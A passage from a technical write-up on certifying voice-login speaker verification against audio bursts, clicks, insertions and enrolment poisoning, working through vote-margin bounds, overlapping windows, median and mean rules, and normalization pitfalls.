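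Let A be the number of votes for the leading decision and B the number against. The attacker touches at most k segments. Each one he flips takes a vote away from the leader and adds one to the other side, so it costs the leader two votes of its lead. After the attack, the leader has at least A − k votes and the other side has at most B + k. The decision stands if A − k > B + k, which is the same as

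A − B > 2k.

In the 20-second login, k is 2, so the lead must be more than four. A vote of eight to two has a lead of six, and the attacker can reduce it only to six to four, so the bank can certify it. A vote of seven to three has a lead of four, so the bank can't certify it because the attacker could force a tie.

The side that wins ties needs a lead of only 2k votes. For example, if the bank rejects on a tie, seven votes to reject against three to accept is safe, because changing two votes makes it five to five, which is still a rejection. But if the seven votes are to accept, the same change turns the acceptance into a rejection, so the result is not safe. Requiring a lead of more than 2k for both sides is simpler and never produces a false certificate.

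An odd number of segments avoids ties if none abstain. With eleven segments, changing two votes could reduce an eight-to-three result only to six to five. Abstentions can produce ties, but the bound still holds because turning an abstention into a vote for the other side reduces the lead by only one vote. The inequality assumes whole votes, so a system that averages the segments' scores needs a different bound.

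The test can be too strict because it assumes that the burst lands where it does the most damage. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, point out that a single margin does not account for the patch's location. A more exact check tries every location and counts only the votes that could change there. For audio, this means checking every set of k consecutive segments, which doesn't require running the model again.

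This cannot help the seven-to-three vote, because any seven accepting segments out of ten include two neighbours. It can help when there are more segments. With 20 one-second segments and a 2.5-second burst, k is 4, and a vote of 14 to six, with its lead of eight, fails the ordinary test. But if the six rejecting segments are the third, sixth, ninth and so on up to the eighteenth, any four consecutive segments include at least one that already votes to reject. The burst can therefore flip at most three accepting votes. The worst result is 11 to nine, so the recording is still accepted.

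The measured gains on photographs are small. When Zhou and colleagues reran the strip method on CIFAR-10 with a five-pixel patch, checking each location raised certified accuracy from 57.1% to 57.2%. Their own method, which also combines votes from rows, columns and blocks, reached 57.8%.

### Letting the windows overlap

When segment boundaries are fixed, half a second of noise across a boundary can corrupt two segments, which together hold four seconds of speech. Overlapping windows, like Levine and Feizi's strips, reduce this effect.

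If two-second windows start every t samples, a burst touches the windows that start during it or in the s − 1 samples before it. There are at most

⌈(m + s − 1)/t⌉

of these. When t equals s, the windows no longer overlap and the formula gives the same k as before. For the 20-second recording and the half-second burst, it gives the following.

| New window every | Windows, each needing one model run | Most that the burst can touch | Share touched | Narrowest vote the bank can certify |
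|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (no overlap) | 10 | 2 | 20% | 8 to 2 |
| 0.5 seconds | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 26 to 14 |
| 1 sample | 320,000 | 39,999 | 12.5% | 200,000 to 120,000 |

These figures treat the recording as a loop, so a window that runs past the end continues from the beginning, as the strips do in Levine and Feizi's images. In speech, this joins the end of one phrase to the start of another, which might confuse the base model. Without the joined windows, there are 37 windows at half-second intervals, and the burst can touch 13.5% of them.

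Starting a window every half second gives nearly all the benefit for four times the work of disjoint segments. Starting one at every sample multiplies the work by another 8,000 for almost no gain. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a similar pattern for images. On ImageNet, one network had a certified accuracy of 38.3% with strips starting at every pixel, 37.6% with one every five pixels and 36.8% with one every ten. The larger steps made it five and ten times faster. Across the networks and step sizes tested, certified accuracy sometimes rose as the strips moved further apart.

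Anyone borrowing from that paper should recompute the number of touched windows. Its appendix gives a formula equivalent to ⌈(m + t − 1)/t⌉, which leaves out the window's length. In the audio example with half-second steps, the formula would give two windows instead of five. The bank would then issue certificates for votes that the burst could overturn.

Overlap helps less as the burst gets longer, and it stops helping when the burst is one sample longer than a segment, because both schemes then have 20% of their votes at risk. The 40 overlapping votes also don't contain four times as much evidence as the ten disjoint ones, since they come from the same 20 seconds of speech. We would need a test on real voices to find out whether genuine customers win 26 of 40 overlapping votes more often than eight of ten disjoint ones.

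### Fifty milliseconds of clicks

Five half-second bursts can reach all ten segments by straddling boundaries, and much shorter sounds can do the same. For example, an attacker could place five 10-millisecond clicks across the boundaries at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 seconds. The clicks last 50 milliseconds in total, or 0.25% of the recording, but they touch every segment, so the bank cannot certify even a unanimous vote.

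Two clicks could overturn the eight-to-two vote. They touch four segments, and flipping those four votes would leave four to accept and six to reject. The same vote is safe against a single two-second burst, even though the burst lasts 100 times as long as those two clicks.

For several patches, Gibert and colleagues add up the chunks that each one could touch, which also gives ten here. With that rule, ten disjoint segments can withstand at most two bursts of up to two seconds each, and only if the vote is unanimous. Overlapping windows don't solve the problem, because five clicks can touch 25 of the 40 windows that start every half second, and slightly more than half of the 320,000 that start at every sample.

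Quite possibly, no such clicks would fool a real system. They would have to change each segment's vote with about five milliseconds of sound at one edge, which a model that pools two seconds of speech may well ignore. But the count still treats every touched segment as lost, because the guarantee must hold for any network.

### When the recording may already have been altered

The bank can apply the count to a recording that an attacker may already have altered, because replacing samples is reversible. If the attacker made the received recording y by replacing one stretch of the original x, then replacing the same stretch of y can restore x. In the notation of the attack budget, y is in B(x) exactly when x is in B(y).

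A certificate computed on y covers every recording in B(y), including the original x, so x would have received the same decision wherever the burst was.

The attacker can still remove the certificate without changing the decision. Suppose the customer's clean recording would score eight to two, and a burst flips two of her votes, so the bank receives a recording that scores six to four. The bank still accepts her, as the certificate on the clean recording guaranteed, but a lead of two is too small to certify the recording it received. If the bank instead rejects every recording it cannot certify, the burst locks her out.

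The received recording is certain to pass the test too only if the clean recording has a lead of more than 4k, because the attack can reduce the lead by 2k and more than 2k must remain. With k = 2, the lead must exceed eight, which requires a unanimous vote. A bank should therefore avoid requiring the certificate for entry unless it is willing to reject many genuine customers whenever there is noise in the room.

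### One extra sample moves every boundary

All of this relies on each sample keeping its position. Inserting one sample at the start of the 20-second recording pushes the last sample of each segment into the next, so all ten segments change and the leftover sample starts an eleventh.

The two recordings would sound practically identical to a listener, and the base model would probably vote the same way on both, but the proof must allow for the vote on every changed segment to flip. An insertion in the sixth segment changes that segment and the four after it, which is already enough to prevent the bank from certifying a unanimous vote.

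A bystander with a loudspeaker cannot do this, because his sound changes the values of the samples but not their number.

Gibert and colleagues handle insertions by using the structure of program files. A Windows program consists of headers and sections, and their system pads each with zeros to a whole number of chunks before splitting the file. If an attacker adds content at the end of a section or between two sections, the following section still starts on a chunk boundary and its votes don't change. The added chunks bring new votes instead of flipping old ones, so each reduces the lead by only one vote. The published rule therefore requires a lead of Δ instead of 2Δ.

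That rule appears to require a lead that is one vote too small. Suppose a file has ten 512-byte chunks, the last with only 500 real bytes, and the chunks vote six malicious to four benign. For an added payload of 512 bytes, Δ is 2, so the rule certifies the verdict. But the payload changes the last chunk and creates an eleventh. If the last chunk's vote flips from malicious to benign and the new chunk votes benign, the count becomes five malicious to six benign and the malware passes. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 would fix this. The published certified accuracies for insertions, such as 94.94% for a payload of 10% of the file, may therefore be slightly too high.

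The defence still performed well against an attack that combined several kinds of insertion, tested on 500 malicious programs. The attack reduced the undefended MalConv network's detection rate from 94.2% to 33.0%. With the defence using 512-byte chunks, the rate fell from 96.8% to 85.2%, which was above the certified 81.6%.

A recording has no headers or sections to pad. Pauses between words are unreliable boundaries because an attacker who can edit the file can fill a pause or create a new one.

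Windows that start at every sample can cover insertions. If an attacker inserts m samples at one point, every window that doesn't span that point keeps the same contents, though it may start later in the recording. Its vote also stays the same, as long as the base model isn't told the window's position. The insertion breaks s − 1 of the old windows and creates m + s − 1 new ones, so it reduces the lead by at most m + 2s − 2 votes.

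A 0.64-second insertion, as long as the prefix that silenced Whisper, could remove 74,238 of the 320,000 votes, so the winning side would need roughly 62% of the total. That share is attainable, but one login takes 320,000 model runs. The bank would also have to keep the longer recording whole, because trimming it back to 20 seconds would remove more windows.

### Deleting samples at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) avoids boundaries altogether. It measures an attack on a program by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original file into the altered one. The system deletes each byte with probability p, closes the gaps, and classifies what is left. It repeats this on the order of 1,000 times and takes the majority verdict.

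Suppose two files are r edits apart. With probability of at least pʳ, the random deletions remove every place where they differ, and what remains could have come from either file. The attack can therefore lower the winning verdict's share of the votes, μ, by at most 1 − pʳ. The verdict is safe as long as μ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) / log p.

Both logarithms are negative, so r is positive. There are too many possible deletion patterns to go through them all, so the system estimates μ from its random copies, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

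Guaranteeing robustness to many edits requires deleting almost all of the bytes. Since μ cannot exceed 1, deleting 99.5% of the bytes can certify at most 138 edits. At that setting, Huang and colleagues measured a median guarantee of 137 edits and an accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network. Deleting 99.9% raised the median to 688 but cut accuracy to 83.7%. On a second collection of programs, deleting 99% already lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%, with a median guarantee of 68 edits.

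The two malware teams disagree about which kind of guarantee is more useful. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks on malware detectors don't stay within a single patch, so a certificate like DRSM's doesn't apply to them. Gibert and colleagues reply that attackers commonly add thousands of bytes, far more than RS-Del can certify. Both objections are fair, because RS-Del covers only a few edits, though they can be anywhere in the file, and the chunk vote covers many edits only if they are confined to a few places.

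Gibert and colleagues also compared the two methods directly. RS-Del detected 66.0% of the programs altered by their combined attack, while the chunk-based method detected 85.2%. But they report deleting each byte with a probability of 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues, who designed RS-Del, used probabilities between 90% and 99.9%. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well RS-Del works at the rates its designers used.

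RS-Del's main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edits, but 128 audio samples last only eight milliseconds. To cover a 0.64-second insertion, the system would have to delete about 99.993% of the samples, leaving around 22 of the original 320,000, too few for anyone to recognise a voice.

Huang and colleagues also allow edits to whole blocks instead of single elements. If the bank treated each 10 milliseconds of audio as one block, the same insertion would count as 64 edits, and about 22 of the 2,000 original blocks would remain after each round of deletion. Those blocks would still add up to only a fifth of a second of speech, in fragments. The certificate would also cover only insertions of whole blocks, because a single extra sample would change every later block.

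Another option is to describe the input with features whose positions don't depend on its length. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, divide 2,381 features of a program into groups of about 50, blank out a fifth of the groups at random, add noise to some of the rest, and take a vote over 50 such copies. Inserting bytes then doesn't shift the boundaries between groups. However, the guarantee covers a limited amount of change to the features, and one inserted byte can change several of them, so the guarantee can't be converted into a limit on bytes. A speaker embedding of the whole recording would have the same drawback.

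None of these methods can practically certify a voice login against insertions. A bank using the segment vote should claim robustness only against replaced samples, and should make its own recording of the call so that the caller has no file to edit. It also needs to rule out gaps and repeats in the audio it receives, since a single lost sample shifts the segment boundaries just as an attacker's edit would.

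## Turn segment results into an accept or reject decision

Requiring a lead of more than 2k votes applies the same standard to acceptance and rejection. A bank may want more than a bare majority before it gives a caller access to an account. It can pick a number t and accept the caller only if at least t segments vote to accept.

Let a be the number of accept votes that a recording receives. An attacker who can touch k segments can remove at most k of those votes, or add at most k. The bank can therefore certify an acceptance if

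a − k ≥ t

and a rejection if

a + k < t.

Each test covers changes in only one direction, because only losing accept votes can overturn an acceptance and only gaining them can overturn a rejection. In the 20-second login with ten segments and k = 2, setting t to 6 gives the earlier majority rule with ties rejected.

### Where to set the bar

The table shows how the result changes with t for the same login.

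| Accept votes required (t) | Certified acceptance | No certificate | Certified rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 to 10 votes | 1 to 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 to 10 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| 6 | 8 to 10 | 4 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| 7 | 9 or 10 | 5 to 8 | 0 to 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 6 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

In every row, four vote counts have no certificate; in general, 2k do. Raising t by one shifts this range up by one vote, so the bank can certify a rejection at one more vote count and an acceptance at one fewer. If t is above n − k, where n is the number of segments, even a unanimous vote can't certify an acceptance. If t is k or less, no vote can certify a rejection.

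The bank needs certified acceptances so that brief noise doesn't block a genuine login. A low t is better for this. Certified rejections matter more on a device that visitors can also use.

A low t also makes it easier for ordinary strangers to get in. The bank can compensate by raising τ, the score a segment needs to count as an accept vote, but this can use up the margin gained by lowering t. For example, a recording with eight segments above 0.40 might have only six above 0.45. The bank would have to compare combinations of t and τ on real trials.

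### Asking the caller to say more

To be more cautious, the bank can also accept or reject a speaker only when that decision is certified, and otherwise ask for more speech. With t = 6 and k = 2, a customer with seven votes would have to speak again.

A narrower gap still gives a useful guarantee. Suppose the bank accepts at seven votes or more, rejects at four or fewer, and asks for more speech at five or six. An attacker who changes two votes can lower seven votes to five or raise four to six, but the bank then asks for more speech. No attack within the budget can turn an acceptance into a rejection or the reverse, whatever the recording. In general, if the attacker can change k votes, the gap needs to be only k votes wide. The attacker can still make the customer provide more speech, but this is less of a nuisance than locking her out.

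When more speech arrives, the bank should pool the votes rather than judge each retry separately, which would give a stranger several independent chances to pass. Suppose the customer wins seven votes out of ten in each of two recordings, and the bank now requires 12 of 20. If the budget allows one burst across both recordings, k is still 2 and her 14 votes are just enough for a certificate. If it allows one burst in each, k is 4 and the certificate fails. More speech gives the bank a steadier estimate of the voice, but it doesn't reduce the share of votes at risk if the number of bursts allowed grows with it.

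Individual segments can also abstain, for example when they contain only silence. If the bank counts an abstention as a missing accept vote and keeps t fixed, both tests still hold unchanged.

### Votes, mean and median

So far each segment has voted to accept or reject, which discards how close its score was to the threshold. The bank could instead take the mean or median of the segment scores. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) includes counterparts of all three methods in its list of known forms of randomized smoothing. In those forms, voting is used to prove that the answer stays the same, while the mean and median are used to prove that a number stays within bounds. For verification, the bank needs both bounds to be on the same side of τ.

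Suppose the ten segments of a login score 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47, 0.44, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.28 against the customer's template (invented numbers, as elsewhere in this example). With τ = 0.40, eight segments count as votes to accept. The median is 0.48 and the mean is 0.471, so all three rules accept her.

Now an attacker replaces the two highest-scoring segments with sounds that score −1, the lowest possible cosine similarity. Six accept votes remain, which still meets t = 6, and the median falls to 0.425, still above the threshold. The mean falls to 0.151, so the mean rule would reject her.

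To find the worst case for any set of scores, we sort them from highest (s₁) to lowest (sₙ) and write S for their sum. Requiring t votes is the same as comparing the t-th highest score with τ. If the attacker pushes the top k scores to the bottom, the score in position t + k moves up to position t. When n is even, the two middle scores that make up the median shift in the same way. Replacing a score sᵢ with −1 reduces the sum by sᵢ + 1, so the attacker lowers the mean most by replacing the highest scores.

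| Rule | Number compared with τ | Lowest value after an attack | Highest value after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | s_t | s_(t+k) | s_(t−k) |
| Median, n even | (s_(n/2) + s_(n/2+1)) / 2 | (s_(n/2+k) + s_(n/2+k+1)) / 2 | (s_(n/2−k) + s_(n/2−k+1)) / 2 |
| Mean | S / n | (S − the k highest scores − k) / n | (S − the k lowest scores + k) / n |

The bank can certify acceptance if the lowest value is at least τ, and rejection if the highest value is below τ. If a position in the table is below 1 or above n, the attacker's score is used instead, so the value is −1 in the third column and 1 in the fourth.

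The mean does badly because it includes the full value of the attacker's scores. If the two replaced segments had scored 0.30 instead of −1, the median would still have been 0.425, but the mean would have been 0.411 and passed. In this example the mean is safe only if the bank can prove that no sound scores below 0.245. The bank can't rule out scores near −1 without analysing the network, though perhaps no real sound scores that low.

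Genuine scores may also be too low to absorb the loss. If all ten segments had the same score, that score would have to be at least 0.75 for the mean to still meet this threshold after two were replaced. In *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average similarity of only 0.538 between a person's first recording and others made within a day, with a widely used embedding network.

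Limiting the range of the scores helps. If the bank raises every score below 0.30 to 0.30 and lowers every score above 0.50 to 0.50, the worst-case mean in the example is 0.407, which is enough. As the range around τ narrows, the mean behaves more like a vote, until each score is effectively a yes or a no.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, explain the difference using a statistic's breakdown point, the share of values that someone must corrupt to move it without limit. The mean's breakdown point is zero and the median's is 50%. Cosine scores lie between −1 and 1, so one segment can move the mean of ten scores by at most 0.2, which is still more than the gap between 0.471 and the threshold.

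They study attackers who tamper with training data, but the core of their proof concerns any list of numbers in which someone has replaced a few. For an odd number T of values, the median stays at or below a limit ξ as long as the number of replacements is at most

R = (number of values at or below ξ) − ⌈T/2⌉.

If the values are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the limit is 5.4, four values are within the limit and R is 1. When the aim is instead to keep a score from falling, the equivalent condition is a − k ≥ t, with t set to a bare majority. So for an odd number of segments, the median and the majority vote give the same decisions and the same certificates.

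Voting and the median differ slightly when the number of scores is even. If the eighth score in the example were 0.37 instead of 0.41, the customer would have seven votes, and the bank couldn't certify the acceptance at t = 6. The median could fall only to 0.405, so the bank could still certify an acceptance based on it. But the median makes rejections a little harder to certify. Voting seems the better default because the bank can choose t, whereas the median always requires about half the scores to pass.

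### Giving the segments credit for their own robustness

All three worst cases assume that an attacker who changes any part of a segment fully controls its score. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the equivalent assumption in their setting overly pessimistic and show how to relax it. If we know the least amount of tampering needed to flip each vote, we can add up the smallest of these amounts until enough votes would flip to change the result. The decision is safe against any total amount of tampering below that sum.

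This could deal with clicks that straddle segment boundaries. Suppose the bank could prove that flipping any segment's vote requires changing at least 320 of its samples, or 20 milliseconds. With eight accept votes and t = 6, an attacker must flip three votes, which means changing at least 960 samples. Five clicks of 10 milliseconds contain only 800 samples, so they can't overturn the acceptance even if they touch all ten segments.

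The hard part is proving how much an attacker must change to flip each vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, did this for attackers who change training labels, using a mathematical description that holds for very wide neural networks. On CIFAR-10, their method certified up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median case than plain vote counting, with a hundredth as many models. They say that networks of ordinary width still need effective certificates of this kind. For now, a bank with an ordinary speaker network would have to assume that any segment an attacker alters gives the wrong result.

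### A corrupted template reaches every vote

The certificate also assumes that the customer's template is uncorrupted. The system scores every segment against that template, so an attacker who corrupts it can change all ten votes without altering the login recording.

Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, tested how well this works. When they enrolled with two commercial assistants, Amazon's Alexa asked for four phrases and Apple's Siri for three. Their experiments used ten enrolment recordings per account. The attacker intercepted the enrolment and replaced five of the recordings with his own voice, and the system averaged all ten embeddings. The attacker could then log in with his natural voice 88.0% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the network and the speech collection.

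A simple calculation shows why averaging lets him in. Suppose the embeddings of the customer and the attacker are at right angles, so that their similarity is zero, and that each person's recordings all give the same embedding. If the attacker supplies a share f of the enrolment recordings, he scores

f / √(f² + (1 − f)²)

against the averaged template. Replacing half gives him 0.71, and so does the customer's own voice. Replacing one phrase out of three gives him 0.45, which passes a threshold of 0.40, and one out of four gives him 0.32, which doesn't. Real scores would differ because a person's recordings vary. In this idealised case, though, all ten of his segments would receive the same score, so he would win a unanimous vote and the bank would certify his acceptance.

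The same team also tried poisoning the training data by labelling the attacker's recordings as those of 5% or 10% of the training speakers. This raised the attack's success rate for one network and lowered it for the other. Replacing the enrolment recordings alone was enough for the attack to work.

Other researchers doubt that attackers have this much access. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes the assumptions behind an attack that replaces half of the enrolment data as unrealistic. Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, call changing 50% of the training data impractical and test an attacker who controls 5%. That objection only partly applies, because the half in Li, Baird and Lin's experiment was half of one customer's enrolment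 recordings. When enrolment takes three phrases, an attacker who replaces one of them controls a third of the template. The attacker still has to intercept the enrolment, and opportunities to do that are much rarer than logins.

The attacker might not have to intercept anything if he can get near the customer while she enrols. *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound* (Li, Ze and colleagues, 2023) describes a sound designed to play at frequencies people can't hear. Imperfections in the phone's microphone convert it into audible frequencies in the recording, where it mixes with her voice. The template then matches both the customer and the attacker's sound.

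In digital tests on 12 victims, the researchers added the sound to all three enrolment recordings and averaged the embeddings. Against one verification network, the attacker's sound later passed about 96% of the time. The victims themselves still passed more than 97% of the time, so they would have had little reason to notice. In a test that varied the sound's length, the attack succeeded 24% of the time at 1.5 seconds and 100% at four seconds.

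Templates can also cause errors without an attacker. Zhang, Li and colleagues stored one recording per speaker and set the threshold so that about 2% of impostor recordings passed. Within a day of enrolment, 29.8% of genuine recordings scored below that threshold, and after about a year, 55.6% did. A newer network cut these rates to 5.2% and 13.0% respectively. As a template ages, the customer gets fewer votes from her segments, and the bank can certify fewer of her logins.

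The usual remedy is to update the template with recordings from later logins, but each update exposes enrolment to attack again. If the bank accepts an impostor and averages his voice into the template, another mistake becomes more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a higher score for an update than for a match, though some wrong matches still score high enough to update the template.

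### Splitting the features as well as the training data

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes feature partition aggregation, a method designed for images and tables that uses one vote count to cover tampering both before and after deployment. The method divides the input features, such as the pixel positions in an image, into groups that don't overlap, and trains a separate model on each group. One model might use only pixels 1, 11, 21 and so on, in every training and test image. An attacker who alters pixel 11 can therefore affect only that model, even if he also alters it in all the training images.

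Their simpler certificate gives each model one vote and uses the same margin rule as Levine and Feizi, but counts altered features instead of touched strips. A feature that the attacker alters in both training and test data counts once. The main result holds only if the training labels are unaltered.

The second certificate uses a run-off. The models' votes first determine the top two classes, and then each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose four models vote for classes 0, 0, 1 and 2. In a single round, class 0 leads class 1 by only one vote, which is too small a lead to certify any robustness. But if the model that voted for class 2 scores class 0 above class 1, class 0 wins the run-off three to one, and the prediction is safe against one altered feature. An attacker can defeat the winner either by beating it in the run-off or by keeping it out of the top two,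 so the certificate uses whichever takes fewer changes.

On CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed the median test image against changes to 11 pixels with a single round of voting and 13 with a run-off. The best version of Levine and Feizi's earlier random-pixel defence reached 10, and it covered only changes to the test image. On MNIST, the single round reached 9 pixels and the run-off 12, while the older defence reached 10. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about seven milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the older defence, but training the 115 separate models took roughly ten times as long.

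The broader guarantee can mean certifying fewer images when the attack has a known shape. For a square patch five pixels wide, the run-off version certified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57.7% for the strip method described earlier. For rectangles of 24 pixels, feature partition aggregation certified 41.6% regardless of shape, while the strip method certified between zero and 72.7%, depending on the shape.

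A bank can't copy the method directly. Accepting or rejecting is a choice between two classes, so the run-off adds nothing. Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best image results by spreading each model's pixels evenly across the picture, but the same grouping would be useless against a burst in audio. If ten audio models each received every tenth sample, a half-second burst would reach all ten. Each model has to receive consecutive samples so that a burst affects only a few votes.

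The protection for training data doesn't carry over either, because the segment vote uses one base model for every segment. The bank could train ten networks, each on a different two-second position in the training recordings. That would help only against someone who tampers with the same few seconds of every recording, which seems unlikely. The method makes more sense when each group of features has its own source. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which an attacker controls one sensor. Enrolment recordings can also be separate sources if the bank stops averaging them.

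### One template per enrolment recording

Suppose the customer makes ten enrolment recordings and the bank stores ten templates. It compares the first segment of a login with the first template, the second segment with the second, and so on. An attacker who corrupts c of the enrolment recordings can change at most c votes, and touching k segments of the login can change k more. The bank can certify acceptance if

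a − k − c ≥ t.

With t = 6 and k = 2, nine accept votes certify the decision against one corrupted recording, and a unanimous vote certifies it against two. No published work appears to have tested this on speech, so these calculations and the ones that follow are illustrative.

Few customers would sit through ten recordings. With only three recordings, one template would have to cover four segments and the other two would cover three each, so one bad template could change four votes. Even a unanimous vote would then fail, because 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, which is less than six.

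Comparing every segment with every template works better. A segment votes to accept if it matches at least two of the three templates. If it matches all three, its vote is secure, because corrupting one template can't change it. With at least t + k secure votes, the bank can certify acceptance against one corrupted template and k touched segments together. Eight secure votes would be enough in the example. The network still processes each segment only once, so the extra comparisons add almost no computation.

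The drawback is that genuine segments have to match templates made from a single phrase, which may be less reliable than an average. If a genuine segment matches all three only 70% of the time, the customer gets seven secure votes on average, one fewer than a certificate requires. Some evidence suggests that keeping examples separate need not hurt performance. When Zhang, Li and colleagues grouped synthetic speech by speaker under changing recording conditions, separate examples gave a grouping score of 96.6%, compared with 93.5% for a running average. But their system averaged the best few matches instead of taking a vote, so a bank that copied it would lose the guarantee.

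Separate templates would also change the result of the attack that replaces five of the ten recordings. If a segment has to match at least six templates, the attacker is rejected because his voice matches only the five he replaced. The customer is rejected too, because her voice matches only the other five. This is better than accepting both of them, and she will probably report the problem. If the attacker replaces a sixth recording, he gets in.

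This assumes that an attacker who corrupts one enrolment recording can't also corrupt the others. If the customer records three phrases in one sitting, the ultrasound attack can corrupt all three. An intruder on her home network could replace every file she uploads that evening, and one with access to the bank's database could overwrite every template. Recording on different days, over different connections, would make c a more believable limit, but it would also make enrolment more tedious. It would not stop an impostor who opens the account in the customer's name and makes every recording himself.

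The same network also computes all the templates. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes how an attacker can poison a speaker network's training data so that a clicking sound makes it recognise a chosen person. The attack on verification succeeded more than 90% of the time when the enrolled customer's voice had a similarity above 0.80 to that of a speaker in the training data. Most enrolled speakers were less similar than that. Even with a poisoned network, a click confined to two segments can change only two votes. But an impostor who controls the whole recording can put a click in every segment, and the network would then match every segment to all of the customer's templates.

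## Keep each segment's features independent of the rest

Every certificate so far assumes that changing one segment leaves the votes of all the others exactly as they were. Write v_j(x) for the vote of segment j in recording x. The proof needs

v_j(x′) = v_j(x) whenever x and x′ have the same samples in segment j.

A segment's vote can also depend on anything fixed before the call, such as the network's weights, the threshold and the customer's template, but not on any other part of the recording. Levine and Feizi met this condition for images by replacing everything outside the strip with a "null" value, encoded in extra colour channels so that it differed from every real colour. An audio system can leave the other segments out. If the network needs a longer input, the system can pad the segment with zeros or with the segment's own samples, but not with audio from neighbouring segments.

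A segment's features must stay exactly the same when other parts of the recording change. If a segment scores 0.4001 against a threshold of 0.40, a change too small to notice can flip its vote.

### One click changes ten scores

The earlier 20-second login example has ten two-second segments, a threshold of 0.40 and a requirement of six accept votes. Before splitting the recording, the software applies peak normalization, which scales the whole recording so that its largest sample reaches full scale. The customer's largest sample is at a quarter of full scale, so the software multiplies every sample by four.

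Now a click pushes a single sample to full scale. The software multiplies the whole recording by one instead of four, so the nine segments without the click reach the base model 12 decibels quieter than before. In this invented example, the lower volume reduces each of their scores by 0.08.

| Segment, by clean score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
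| Clean recording | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Click in segment 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The customer's eight accept votes fall to four, and the bank rejects her. The bank subtracted k = 2 from eight and certified that at least six votes would remain, but the true k was ten.

The fault can be hard to spot. Multiplying a waveform by g adds log g² to the log energy in every frequency band, so a base model that subtracts each segment's own average log energy cancels most of the change. Some remains because software usually adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, and samples may have been rounded after scaling. The safe remedy is to use a constant gain or scale each segment by its own peak.

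Loudness normalization has the same weakness, although it responds to average power instead of a single sample. A half-second burst 20 decibels above the speech raises the average power of a 20-second recording about 3.5 times, so normalization turns the rest of the recording down by 5.4 decibels. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* recommends that studies of randomized smoothing report how they set the gain. Reporting this would be just as useful in studies of segment voting.

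A more drastic alternative is to keep only the sign of each sample, because turning the volume up or down doesn't change a sign (unless a quiet sample rounds to zero). But this reduces accuracy much more than scaling each segment separately. In *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness*, Topbas, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) tested sign-only audio on six verification models trained on ordinary speech. The best equal error rate was 9.47%, from a model that scored 1.19% on unmodified speech.

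### How far a change can spread

Some processing carries a change only a short distance. Suppose each vote depends on its own segment of s samples and on h further samples beyond the segment's edges. The segments then act like overlapping windows that are s + h samples long and start every s samples, so the earlier formula for windows applies. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, use the same formula in a defence for image classifiers. A burst of m samples reaches at most

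k = ⌈(m + s + h − 1)/s⌉

segments.

In the 20-second login, a half-second burst still gives k = 2 as long as h is no more than 24,001 samples, or 1.5 seconds. A leak of a few milliseconds therefore doesn't weaken the certificate here, provided the bank has included it in the calculation. But a statistic computed over the whole recording makes every vote depend on every sample, so the bank can't certify anything.

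### Echoes, gain control and codecs

Echoes lengthen a burst before any software receives it. Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, but a 16-bit recording can still pick up a loud sound after it has faded that much. A full-scale sound has to fade by about 96 decibels before it is smaller than half the step between neighbouring sample values, which takes about 1.6 reverberation times at a steady rate of decay.

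The bank can add this tail to the length of the burst and recompute k. The table gives k for a half-second burst, using illustrative reverberation times of 0.6 seconds for an office and two seconds for a large hall.

| Place | Burst with echoes | k for ten two-second segments | k for ten one-second segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No echoes | 0.5 s | 2 | 2 |
| Office | 1.46 s | 2 | 3 |
| Large hall | 3.7 s | 3 | 5 |

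In the office, the two-second segments still need six accept votes, while the one-second segments need nine instead of eight. In the hall, the two-second segments need nine votes, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify an acceptance with one-second segments. The customer's own echoes also cross segment boundaries, but this is harmless because the attacker doesn't change them.

Even a sound smaller than half a quantization step can change how a sample rounds, so a strict proof has to treat the very end of the tail as faint noise, which the vote count doesn't cover.

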